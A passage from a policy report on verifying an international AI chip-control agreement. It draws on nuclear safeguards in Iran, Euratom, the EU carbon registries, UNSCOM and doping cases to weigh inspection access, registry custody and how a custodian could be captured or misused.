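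The IAEA has never inspected the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there on the 13th, the day the bombing began. Diplomats think the plant is inside a tunnel complex, but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In February the agency asked to examine the plant's design, at an office in Tehran if necessary, but Iran did not arrange it. The agency had also seen regular traffic at the tunnel entrance in satellite images.

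An earlier restriction had made such a surprise more likely. Under the current rule, a state gives the agency design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant. In 2021 Iran went back to an older rule, which requires that information only 180 days before nuclear material arrives. A chip registry should ask owners for notice when they decide to build a large data centre, so that inspectors can see it before the servers are running.

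In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is*, 2026). It also said it worried about the secrecy of the agency's information. Grossi suggested a gradual return. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that no technical reason was keeping inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The only inspections in the previous quarter had again been at Bushehr.

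This case is unusual because the United States, one of those four powers, had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Most host states that obstruct a chip registry would not have lost their data centres to air strikes. The restrictions that an ordinary State H could copy are those of 2021 to 2023, which came before the war.

### What a gap in the evidence costs

The IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge over all the declared nuclear material at the damaged Iranian sites. A return visit could repair part of the loss for the uranium, because inspectors could weigh what they found and compare it with the last figure, 440.9 kg. If they found 400 kg, they would have to decide whether the rest was under rubble or in a secret workshop. By the agency's yardstick, the whole stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting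 Iran to UN Security Council*. The missing 40.9 kg would therefore be almost enough for one.

The centrifuges are a harder problem because there is no recent figure to compare with. Inspectors have not been able to verify production at the manufacturing workshops since February 2021. They could count the centrifuges that Iran chose to show them, but could not tell how many it had made. Before the war, the agency had already warned that a new baseline would take a long time to establish and would remain uncertain.

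Declared chips resemble the uranium, and chips from State H's own factory resemble the centrifuges. After a year's absence, inspectors could sample the 280,000 registered serial numbers again within weeks. This would show that the chips were present, but not what they had computed during that year. The factory's output would be harder to verify. If it could make 2,000 chips a month, State H might have 24,000 new ones, and the inspectors' main figures for output would come from the ministry that had kept them out. State H's memory purchases abroad might help inspectors check those figures, if it still bought its memory there.

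Recordings that arrive late are still useful for reconstructing an inventory but much less useful for stopping a training run, which may have ended before anyone watches them. Cameras at a chip factory or data centre should therefore transmit while they record, and the agreement should call for same-day investigation of any break in transmission.

### American end-use checks in China

The closest existing case for chips is the end-use check, in which US Commerce Department officials visit the foreign buyer of a controlled product. They may visit before granting an export licence, to check that the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to check that the product is where it should be. A 2004 understanding between the department and China's Ministry of Commerce governs visits in China. The ministry arranges them and its officials go along, so American officers can't visit a warehouse in Shenzhen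 unannounced.

By 2022, American officials said, China's commerce ministry had prevented checks for more than two years, a period that included the country's pandemic closures. The US Commerce Department had little leverage over the ministry, so it put pressure on the companies. On 7 October 2022, the day it announced sweeping controls on AI chips, it also set deadlines for checks. If a government prevented a check for 60 days after the American request, the department would start to put the company on its Unverified List. Suppliers to a listed company cannot use licence exemptions and must get a signed statement from it before shipping even goods that need no licence. After another 60 days without a check, the department would start moving the company to the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to ship most American goods to companies on that list, and the department usually refuses.

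The ministry began to cooperate within weeks. In December 2022 the department took 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing checks on them, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Moscow still prevented the checks. It removed 27 more Chinese companies from the Unverified List in August 2023, shortly before the US commerce secretary visited Beijing.

Chinese companies wanted American goods and could ask their government to help obtain them. Russian companies had already lost most of that trade after the invasion of Ukraine, so the threat had little force. A rule like this would work on State H as long as its cloud companies relied on foreign chips, but would weaken as its own factory grew. It would also punish companies for a decision they may have opposed, which is unfair, though less so when the state owns the company.

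The visits provide only limited evidence. A ministry with 60 days to arrange a check also has time to prepare the warehouse for it, and the department's figures don't show how many of the companies that passed would have done so without warning. The department's enforcement agency is also short of staff and money. Avellar and Grunewald note that the Trump administration requested $450 million for it for 2027, and they doubt that even this would close the gap. They would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports.

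### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop an abusive request only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

The timetable is strict by diplomatic standards:

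1. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its airport or other point of entry.
2. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
3. The host may negotiate over the boundary of the inspection and the areas that inspectors may see, but it must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival.
4. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless both sides extend it.

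A host that used all the time allowed would have about five days between the minimum notice and the inspectors' entry. It could also protect secrets through "managed access", which lets it cover equipment, limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms, and log off computers. Logging off computers makes sense in a chemical plant, but in a data centre it would prevent inspectors from testing whether the chips worked, so a chip agreement would need to change that right.

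No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States has accused several members of keeping chemical weapons programmes, but it has preferred private talks and public reports. A government that demands an inspection may reveal its intelligence sources, looks foolish if the team finds nothing, and invites a demand in return. American law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although the convention doesn't allow such refusals.

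Syria's record makes it hard to believe that the mere threat of a challenge inspection has deterred cheating under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as supporters can argue. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared 26 sites. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said there might be more than 100 others. Members had suspected for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they still didn't request a challenge inspection, the strongest tool they had.

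*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft AI treaty, includes challenge inspections among several ways to find existing chips. The treaty will need a version that governments actually use. One precedent is the 1986 Stockholm agreement on military exercises in Europe, which obliged every state to accept up to three inspections a year and to admit the team within 36 hours of a request. The United States inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, the agreement's first year. A yearly quota makes a request closer to routine, so it needn't be a public accusation. An international inspectorate could go further and choose some of the undeclared sites it inspects at random.

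### What a delay is worth to State H

At half speed, State H's 20,000 hidden chips deliver 10^19 operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10^23 a day. If an agreement banned training runs above 10^24 operations, as Scher and colleagues propose, State H would pass the limit in about 28 hours. It would reach 2 × 10^25, Epoch AI's estimate of the operations used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, in about 23 days.

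In 90 days the chips would deliver about 7.8 × 10^25 operations. That is still far below the roughly 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which would take State H 19 months. Access disputes have lasted anything from days to years:

| Delay | Length | Operations by State H's hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Usual notice under the Additional Protocol | 24 hours | 8.6 × 10^23 |
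| Entry under the Stockholm agreement | 36 hours | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Longest lawful delay in a challenge inspection, after minimum notice | 5 days | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Iraq's agriculture ministry, July 1992 | about 3 weeks | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Both stages of the 2022 American timetable | 120 days | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Two suspected sites in Iran, January to August 2020 | about 7 months | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Iran's bombed sites, June 2025 to 19 November 2026 | 17 months | 4.5 × 10^26 |

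Assuming half speed favors State H. Meta's published figures for its largest Llama 3 model imply that its chips averaged about a third of full speed, and at that rate each of State H's training runs would take 50% longer. State H would also need a good network between its chips, which is harder to build if they are split among twenty buildings. But training methods improve, so a fixed number of operations produces a better model each year. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model of early 2025, took only about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so State H could complete a run of that size even within the five days of a challenge inspection.

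No inspectorate could regularly get a team into an unfamiliar site within 28 hours unless its staff already lived in the country. Under a 10^24 limit, inspectors therefore can't stop a first violation in progress and can only deter it by making discovery likely enough. A training run of the GPT-4 class or above takes long enough that a team arriving in the first week could stop most of it.

Delay also gives a state time to remove evidence, which is a bigger problem with chips than with uranium. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at a workshop in Tehran for about six months and renovated the building during that time, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. In 2020 samples from the two sites in the table also contained uranium, although Iran had refused access for months. State H's 20,000 chips would fit in about 2,500 servers, which a few dozen lorries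 could carry away, and someone could copy the finished model on to a handful of disks.

The Iraqi case is the more likely pattern. In July 1992 inspectors wanted to search the agriculture ministry in Baghdad for weapons documents, and Iraq kept them out for about three weeks. When a team finally went in, it found nothing. After that delay, the search could not show whether Iraq had removed the documents or they had never been there.

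### Rules that treat refusal as a violation

A guilty state will obstruct inspectors if the penalty for doing so is smaller than the penalty it expects from letting them in. Suppose that State H would face $10 billion in sanctions if inspectors proved it had a hidden site, and that a prompt inspection has an 80% chance of finding the site. Letting the inspectors in would cost State H $8 billion on average, so it will refuse if the penalty for refusing is less than that. An inspection only inconveniences an honest state. The penalty for refusal should therefore be close to the penalty for the suspected violation.

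Under anti-doping rules, an athlete who refuses a test faces the same standard four-year ban as one who tests positive for steroids. Three missed tests or failures to report whereabouts within 12 months are also a violation, even if each had an excuse. A chip agreement could count obstruction in the same way, so that a late visa, a refused specialist and a locked room within one year added up to a breach, although a state is much harder to ban than an athlete.

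Nuclear law also treats a failure to allow verification as serious, but enforcement can be slow. The IAEA's statute requires its board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but reported it only on 9 September 2026, 454 days later. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against. The four Western powers said they had postponed this "mandatory action" to give Iran more chances, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that the Security Council is still unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any measure.

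The board had reason to fear that another vote would make it harder to get inspectors back, because Iran had responded to the censure of 2022 by removing cameras and to the resolution of November 2025 by cancelling the Cairo agreement. But patience didn't bring the inspectors back either. Automatic penalties would ease this dilemma, since no government would have to choose when to provoke State H. The American timetable of 2022 was nearly automatic, but its two 60-day periods would have to shrink to a few days for chips.

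Automatic rules need an exception for honest reasons to keep inspectors out, such as a fire, a military secret or a war. With data centres, unlike nuclear plants, State H could cut the building's power until the dispute ended, and the inspectorate could confirm this with satellite heat images and a meter on the supply line. The chips couldn't run, so State H would gain no computation by prolonging the dispute. It might still use the time to empty the building, so inspectors would need to watch the exits, as the Chemical Weapons Convention provides. The owner of an ordinary warehouse would lose little by agreeing to a power cut. A hospital couldn't agree to one, but it would have little reason to keep inspectors out of its basement.

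If State H refused both the visit and the shutdown, other members could stop selling it chips and memory the same week. That would hurt a country that had imported 240,000 of its 300,000 chips, but it would not switch off the 20,000 chips already in the building.

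## Accounts kept by the international body itself

Under national accounting, State H's ministry keeps the master copy of the accounts and the international inspectorate keeps a second set. An agreement could instead give the inspectorate's version precedence when the two differ. It could also let the international body decide who writes entries, approve transfers, or own the equipment that monitors the chips. Euratom, the nuclear community of the European Union's member states, has done much of this since 1958. The EU did some of it for its carbon market in 2012.

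### Five degrees of custody

At the lowest degree of international custody, the body only receives a copy of the national accounts, as the IAEA does. It can see that a new report contradicts an old one, but if the ministry calls the old figure a mistake, the new figure stands until inspectors disprove it.

An international body that holds the master record decides which figures apply while a correction is under review. If State H wanted to reclassify 5,000 working chips as scrap in last year's figures, it would have to submit a correction with evidence, and the chips would stay on its account until the body accepted the change.

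The body can also control who may make entries. It could give each data centre operator its own login and accept no entries from the ministry. The ministry could still order operators to lie, but more people would know about the fraud. If State H spread the false entries over 20 operators and two people at each had to know, 40 more people would be involved. If each had the same 1% yearly chance of talking as before, there would be a 33% chance each year that at least one of them did. The gain is much smaller if a single state-owned company runs most of the data centres.

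If the international body must approve each transfer, a sale or move has no legal effect until the body confirms it. This works very well for things that exist only as records, such as money in a bank account, but a lorry can carry a chip to another building without approval. Foreign sellers, banks and insurers would still have a reason to avoid unapproved chips.

At the highest degree of international custody, the body owns the seals, cameras and power meters and receives their data directly. Only this arrangement gives it evidence that neither the operator nor the ministry produced. It is also the easiest to obstruct, because the equipment is in the host state's buildings. In Iran, the IAEA had cameras in the workshops but Iran held the recordings, so in practice the agency had custody only of the cameras.

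An agreement can combine these powers in almost any way. The IAEA, for example, owns seals and cameras but holds no master record. Another international body could hold the master record without owning any equipment.

### Euratom's direct line to the operator

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Euratom treaty in 1957. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, gives two reasons for Euratom's inspection powers in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). The United States was then the world's largest supplier of nuclear material and insisted that its exports stay in civilian use and remain traceable. Some also saw the system as a way to prevent Germany from developing nuclear weapons.

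In Euratom countries, nuclear companies report directly to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear installation to describe it to the Commission and keep records of the material in it. The company then tells its own government what it has reported, but the government has no right to change the report.

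The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which took effect in July 2025. A company planning a large plant sends a preliminary description as soon as it has settled the main design options, and a complete one at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. Once it holds material, it reports each month's changes, or that there were none, within 15 days of the month's end, about two weeks earlier than the IAEA's template requires. It counts its whole stock every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between counts, and sends the result within 30 days.

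Companies must give advance notice of larger shipments across Euratom's outer border, at least eight working days before packing an export and five before unpacking an import, so that inspectors have time to come and look. Carriers must sign receipts, and brokers must keep records of their deals for at least five years after a contract ends. Both rules would suit the AI chip trade, which also has many middlemen.

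Euratom also has a limited power to approve transfers. Some supplier countries attach conditions to the material they sell, and companies must mark that material with a code in their reports. If a re-export needs the supplier's consent, the shipment may not go ahead until the Commission confirms that consent. A chip registry could handle American re-export conditions in the same way, although China might object to an international body enforcing them.

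For each large plant, the Commission issues a decision that sets the balance areas, counting procedures, seals and cameras. It must first consult the company and its government, and it arranges the equipment with the company.

### Inspectors, penalties and ownership

The Commission recruits its own inspectors. It must consult a member state before an inspector's first assignment there, but not before that inspector's later visits. Inspectors have access "at all times" to places, data and the people who handle the material. The state may send an escort, but the escort may not delay them.

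If anybody opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. When waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and get the court's approval afterwards. In three days, State H's hidden chips could pass the strictest proposed limit on training runs, but they would do only about an eighth of the computing that went into GPT-4. No global inspectorate has a comparable power, though even Euratom's depends on the host, because the Commission has no police and the member state's authorities must get the inspectors in once the order is issued.

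The Commission can also punish companies directly by warning them, withdrawing financial or technical help, putting them under an outside administrator for up to four months, or taking away their nuclear material. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's article lists eight such decisions between 1990 and 2006. Seven were warnings, and in the other, in 1990, the Commission put the German company Advanced Nuclear Fuels under administration. Five of the eight concerned sites in Britain or France, which are nuclear-weapon states and so have no duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept inspections. So few penalties could mean either that operators behaved well or that the Commission was lenient.

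Euratom also owns some of the material. France and Germany argued over this until early 1957, according to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*. A conference that February limited the Community's ownership to "special" fissile materials, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The ownership is mostly formal, since companies keep an unlimited right to use and consume what they have properly acquired. But the Court of Justice gave it some legal effect in 1978, when it reasoned that any loss or misuse of the material necessarily concerns the Community as its owner.

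An international body that owned the chips in the same formal sense would have a good legal argument for making a company return one for inspection. But a state that had hidden 20,000 chips would be very unlikely to give them up just because the body formally owned them.

The treaty also leaves out nuclear material that a state is processing for defence or has placed in a military establishment under an operational plan. France, now the only member with nuclear weapons, can therefore keep its weapons material outside the accounts. A chip registry with the same exception would let State H assign 20,000 chips to its army and lawfully omit them.

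### Two inspectorates in the same plants

During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom's Western European members, as allies, would be inspecting themselves. Under the compromise, which took effect in 1977, the European Commission keeps the central accounts and sends the IAEA monthly reports of every change, and the IAEA still takes its own measurements. China would probably raise the same objection to a registry kept by the United States and its allies.

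The double inspection was wasteful at first, because the IAEA often sent as many inspectors as Euratom to watch Euratom's inspectors work. In 1992 the two bodies agreed that one person should do each job, with checks on quality, and that each body would still reach its own conclusions. They also share laboratories, equipment and training.

Euratom's routine checks, like the IAEA's older safeguards, are a poor way to find secret sites. Euratom inspectors look mainly for errors in operators' accounts, differences between a plant and its description, and missing material. The IAEA gained wider rights in the EU only when the Additional Protocol took effect there in April 2004. Parts of that protocol fall outside Euratom's powers, so negotiators of a chip agreement should not assume that a body with excellent accounts also has the right to search for undeclared chips.

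Central accounts can reveal that material is missing, as they did after a uranium shipment disappeared in 1968. That November, a ship called the *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp with about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate, bound for a company in Milan according to its shipping papers. The uranium never arrived, and most accounts of the case say that Israel obtained it. Euratom noticed because it had a record of the shipment but none of its delivery. However, it noticed months later, had no police to send after the ship, and kept the matter quiet, so the public learned of it only in 1977. In a chip registry, prompt confirmation by buyers could cut the delay in detection from months to days, but the registry would still need police forces willing to investigate.

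### The carbon registries, 2005 to 2012

The EU's carbon market is a second case, and its records were entirely electronic. An allowance is the right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. From 2005, each member state kept a registry in which companies held their allowances. The Commission ran a central log that kept a copy of these records, checked every transfer automatically and could block those that broke the rules.

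The weak point was the national registries' screening of new accounts. Denmark's registry barely checked who was opening an account, and tax fraudsters used it heavily. They bought allowances free of value-added tax in one country, sold them with tax added in another and disappeared without paying the tax. In 2009 Europol put the loss to governments at about €5 billion.

In January 2010 criminals posing as the registry authorities e-mailed companies and collected their passwords. They stole about 250,000 allowances, worth some €3 million, from German companies, and several countries closed their registries for days. That November thieves took 1.6 million allowances from the Romanian accounts of the cement maker Holcim, which recovered 600,000. In January 2011 thieves stole allowances in several countries, including Austria and the Czech Republic, where a bomb threat emptied the registry operator's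 offices around the time of the theft. On 19 January the Commission suspended transfers in every national registry. Each could reopen once it had shown that its security was adequate, and the last did so in April.

The failure came from weak security, not cheating by states. The central log checked the stolen transfers and let them through because the thieves had the right passwords, which made their requests valid. No government is known to have falsified its registry to gain allowances, and the thefts are weak evidence on whether central custody would stop a dishonest ministry.

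The nearest thing to official misconduct came in March 2010, when Hungary sold about two million emission credits that its companies had already used. International rules allowed this because Hungary gave up other units in exchange. Some of the credits returned to the European market anyway, and exchanges stopped trading them. Each credit had a serial number, so traders could tell which came from Hungary.

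The thefts made the security of a single registry more urgent, but the EU had already decided in 2009 to create one for allowances issued from 2012. In June 2012 the Commission moved more than 30,000 accounts from the national systems into the Union Registry. The Commission now runs one database with one set of security rules. These rules required a second person to confirm most transfers and delayed transfers to unfamiliar accounts, so that a company had time to notice a theft.

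National administrators kept the jobs that require local staff. They check applicants' identities, open accounts and suspend suspicious ones. National authorities also oversee the emissions figures, which companies measure themselves and private verifiers check. In 2015 the European Court of Auditors found weaknesses in how some countries handled new accounts and in the monitoring of transactions across borders. Centralisation had replaced 30 or so computer systems of uneven quality, but the new registry's reliability still depended on the information national offices entered.

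The biggest difference between carbon allowances and chips is that an allowance exists only as a registry entry. It cannot be hidden in a warehouse, and if the central database rejects a transfer, the transfer does not happen. Chips are physical, like the emissions that allowances cover, and measuring those emissions stayed with companies and national authorities. A central registry could control licences to buy or run chips almost perfectly and still have only reported information about the chips themselves.

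The two kinds of registry should also treat serial numbers differently. After the thefts, the EU stopped showing account holders the serial numbers of their allowances so that traders would not refuse some for fear that they were stolen. A chip registry, however, depends on buyers refusing chips with the wrong number.

### State H under central custody

Suppose the international body holds the master record and accepts entries only from operators and foreign sellers. The table lists what State H could still try.

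| What State H tries | Power that counters it | What State H can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Changing last year's figures | Holding the master record | Report a false figure from the start |
| Editing an operator's report in the ministry | Controlling who writes | Order the operator to send a false report |
| Omitting 5,000 new imports | Master record that sellers also write to | Buy from a seller outside the agreement |
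| Inventing a sale of 20,000 chips to State J | Approving each transfer | Claim that the chips broke |
| Using 10,000 declared chips for a forbidden run between counts | Owning seals and sensors | Cut the data connection |
| Leaving 20,000 home-made chips out of the opening inventory | None | Nothing more is needed |

Central custody helps most with imported chips. If 20,000 of the missing chips were imported, the body could keep them on State H's account because the sellers had entered them. State H would then have to show where each one went, whereas under national accounts the inspectors would have to show that the ministry's figure was wrong. The chips would be no easier to find, but an agreement could set consequences for failing to account for them, such as a halt to new imports until State H did so.

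The body could also match sellers' entries with operators' receipts itself, without waiting for the ministry's report. The body's staff would have to keep the sellers' lists secret from State H, which could bribe them or recruit them as spies.

Custody does not reveal chips that State H built at home and never reported. Like any other operator, the factory could send the body a false production figure without the ministry's help, and the body would store it unchanged. A secure master record might even do harm, because diplomats and journalists would probably trust a figure more if it came from the international body's own database, although the body had only copied it from State H's factory. The body should therefore mark each entry with its source and say whether anyone has confirmed it independently.

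Inspectors would still need State H's permission to enter its data centres. Harack and colleagues distinguish verification that a state can do alone, such as taking satellite pictures, from cooperative verification, which requires the active participation of the state being checked. Data centre visits remain cooperative wherever the master copy is kept.

### Allies with a court, and rivals without one

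Members admit Euratom's inspectors because refusing would put a lot at risk. The Court of Justice would rule against a member that refused, national courts apply the court's rulings, and members depend on the EU for trade and often for money. If a member breaks the safeguards rules, the Commission can order it to stop by a deadline and, if it does not comply, go straight to the court without the preliminary stages that EU law normally requires. The members were also allies. West Germany accepted close supervision partly because it had little choice and partly because its industry wanted American fuel.

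The United States and China share no court that could enforce inspections, as Euratom's members do. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it. China refused to take part in the arbitration over the South China Sea and rejected the 2016 ruling. The IAEA can't take a state to court. Its safeguards agreements provide for arbitration panels, but nobody has ever brought a case to one, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could copy Euratom's forms and deadlines, but neither government seems likely to let a foreign judge order its police to open a data centre.

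Access to supplies might partly replace the court. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only states with a certified system of AI regulation be allowed to import advanced chips. Access to American fuel gave Euratom's founders a similar incentive. A state that needed 30,000 foreign chips a year might well let its companies report directly to an international body. This incentive, like the American pressure over end-use checks, would weaken as the state made more of its own chips. Argentina and Brazil, once rivals, do run a joint nuclear accounting agency, but each wanted to watch the other, and neither depended on a distant headquarters to do it.

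Parts of Euratom's system could still work between rivals. Direct reports from operators, confirmed deliveries and a master record outside the host's reach can operate without a court if the host state is willing to adopt them. The risk is that it later withdraws. Britain left Euratom in 2020 for political reasons that had little to do with nuclear material. Its operators now send their accounts and plant descriptions to a national regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2025). Britain made new arrangements with the IAEA, so international inspection continued. If State H left a chip agreement, the international body would keep every entry up to that day, including the serial numbers of 280,000 chips, but would receive nothing afterwards.

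## How an international custodian can be captured or misused

An international body that held the master record would know more about the world's AI computing than any single government does today. The entries it used to check State H would also show State H's enemies where to strike and its competitors what it was building. A government that intended to comply fully with the agreement might still refuse to hand over this information because it couldn't be sure who would read it.

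### What a complete register would give away

Large data centres are hard to hide, so the register would add fairly little to what is known about them. Epoch AI already claims to have located the sites that house about 46% of the world's AI chips. Suppose State H keeps 200,000 of its 280,000 declared chips at ten large sites and the rest at thirty smaller ones. A hostile air force probably knows about the ten. From the register, it could learn the locations of the other thirty, along with the number and type of chips in each hall. It could then pick the few buildings whose loss would set State H back most.

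The record of transfers would also reveal a rival's plans. If State H's largest cloud company moved 30,000 chips to one site within a month, anyone who could read the entries would guess that a big training run was coming, long before the company announced a model.

Export controls could also give China a reason to leave smuggled chips out of the registry, even if it meant to respect every limit on training. If more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips did reach China illegally in 2024, as Grunewald and Fist estimate, an honest opening inventory would list them by serial number. The US Commerce Department could then trace each one to the seller who diverted it and cut off the company that now owns it. The agreement could forbid members to use entries for enforcing their own export laws, but an American prosecutor would find it hard to ignore an entry that solved a case.

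The openness a state needs to prove compliance may make it less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues include chip location tracking and data centre inspections among ten ways to check compliance. They expect a state's tolerance for intrusive checks to depend partly on how much it distrusts the other parties.

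Rivals have exchanged target lists before. Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia gave each other the coordinates of their missile silos. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, even after the Kargil war of 1999, under a pledge not to attack them. But in both cases each side received the other's list in return for its own. A state that secretly controlled the chip registry's custodian would get everybody's list without giving anything in return.

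### The UN inspectors in Iraq

An international inspectorate has been captured or misused at least once, though the extent is disputed. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent and paid most of its staff, and the United States supplied much of its technology and intelligence.

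By 1996 Iraq's security services were moving evidence to hide it from inspectors, so an UNSCOM team began listening to their radio traffic with American equipment. The commission's leaders knew about the interception. On 6 January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had also used the intercepts to learn about Saddam Hussein's security apparatus, and that this had helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed the equipment at UNSCOM's request. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, officials said they gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept other material.

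The officials called the extra intelligence a by-product, because the units that hid the weapons also protected the president. Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that Butler denied UNSCOM had ever spied for anybody.

A second operation, which Gellman (1999) described in the *Washington Post*, was more damaging. UNSCOM had cameras at many of the more than 300 Iraqi sites it monitored. Inspectors drove out to collect the tapes until March 1996, when UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's unnamed sources, the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and hid antennas in them to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. Neither Butler nor his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, knew. American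 officials had considered the risk that discovery would discredit international arms control, but judged discovery unlikely.

Washington never confirmed this second operation, though its spokesmen declined to repeat their earlier denials. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians dismantled the stations "all the time" and should have noticed an extra antenna. But the newspaper withheld three technicians' names at the government's request, and the government would have had little reason to ask if the story were invented. The operation probably took place, but the public evidence does not prove it.

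Iraq had already ended the inspections before the disclosures. It expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors in November 1997, banned inspections in August 1998 and banned monitoring that October. The remaining staff left in December, just before the air strikes. But the disclosures gave Iraq's old accusation some support and strengthened the governments that wanted UNSCOM abolished, as Springer noted at the time in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The Security Council replaced the commission in December 1999. Inspectors did not return until 27 November 2002, nearly four years after they had left. The disclosures may not explain the delay, because Iraq had also demanded an end to sanctions and might have kept out any successor.

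UNSCOM's relays resemble the strongest form of chip custody, in which the international body owns the sensors and receives their data directly. A power meter or network monitor inside State H's data centre could have a second function unknown even to the custodian's director. Most of the people best qualified to build such devices would come from the few countries that lead in chips, as would most of the intelligence services most interested in State H.

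### Corrupting or replacing the custodian's leaders

A cheating state can also use the custodian to protect itself. Lamine Diack, a Senegalese politician, led the world athletics federation, then called the IAAF, from 1999 to 2015. In September 2020 a Paris court convicted him of corruption for covering up Russian doping cases, according to DW's *Former IAAF head Diack convicted of corruption* (2020). The court sentenced him to four years in prison, two of them suspended, and fined him €500,000. Part of the case concerned money for a presidential campaign in Senegal.

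According to The Moscow Times (2024), prosecutors alleged that Russian athletes paid €3.2 million under a scheme named "Full Protection" in exchange for the federation's anti-doping officials hiding their results, so the athletes could compete at events such as the 2012 Olympics. Diack admitted that he held back bans after failed tests in 2011, but said he was protecting the federation's finances and hadn't known of the payments. He died in December 2021, before an appeal court heard his case.

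In this case the records were sound. The federation's own monitoring had correctly identified suspicious blood values in athletes, but its leaders didn't act on the results. The court also convicted Valentin Balakhnichev, who had been president of Russia's athletics federation and treasurer of the IAAF at the same time. The evidence concerns payments by athletes and sports officials and doesn't establish that the Russian government ordered them. A government could bribe a custodian's officials in the same way, and more cheaply than it could control 20 data centre operators at home. If State H bribed the three officials who decide which discrepancies go to the board, its register could show 20,000 missing chips for years without consequences.

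The scheme came to light partly because Liliya Shobukhova, a marathon runner who had paid about €450,000 to avoid a ban but was banned anyway, gave evidence to WADA. An inspectorate can't count on State H to come forward if a similar deal fails. It would be safer to send every unresolved discrepancy to all members automatically after a fixed number of days, so that no official could hold one back.

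Large states can also remove a leader they dislike. In April 2002 the United States persuaded members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to dismiss its first director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Washington accused him of mismanagement, while Bustani believed that his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty had obstructed American plans for war. The following year an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not return to the post.

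### Break-ins from outside

An honest custodian can still lose its data to spies. On 13 April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in The Hague. They had parked a hired car beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment in the boot for breaking into its Wi-Fi network. The OPCW was then examining the nerve agent used in England against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and a suspected chemical attack by Russia's ally Syria. The Dutch expelled the men that day and published the evidence in October, while Russia called the visit routine.

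The attempt failed because the Netherlands, which hosts the OPCW, has a capable counterintelligence service that was watching. A chip custodian would depend on its host country for the same protection, and that country's own spies would be well placed to break in.

Other attempts have succeeded. WADA's central database records where athletes will be each day, so that testers can find them without notice. In August 2016 somebody used a stolen password to open the account of Yuliya Stepanova, the runner who had helped expose Russian doping and was living at a secret address in the United States. The account could be used to find her, and she and her husband moved. Weeks later, hackers whom American prosecutors have since identified as GRU officers began publishing athletes' medical records from the same database.

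Spies also target a custodian's leaders. In December 2004 the *Washington Post* reported, citing American officials, that the United States had intercepted dozens of telephone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats, and was searching them for grounds to oppose his third term, which he went on to win.
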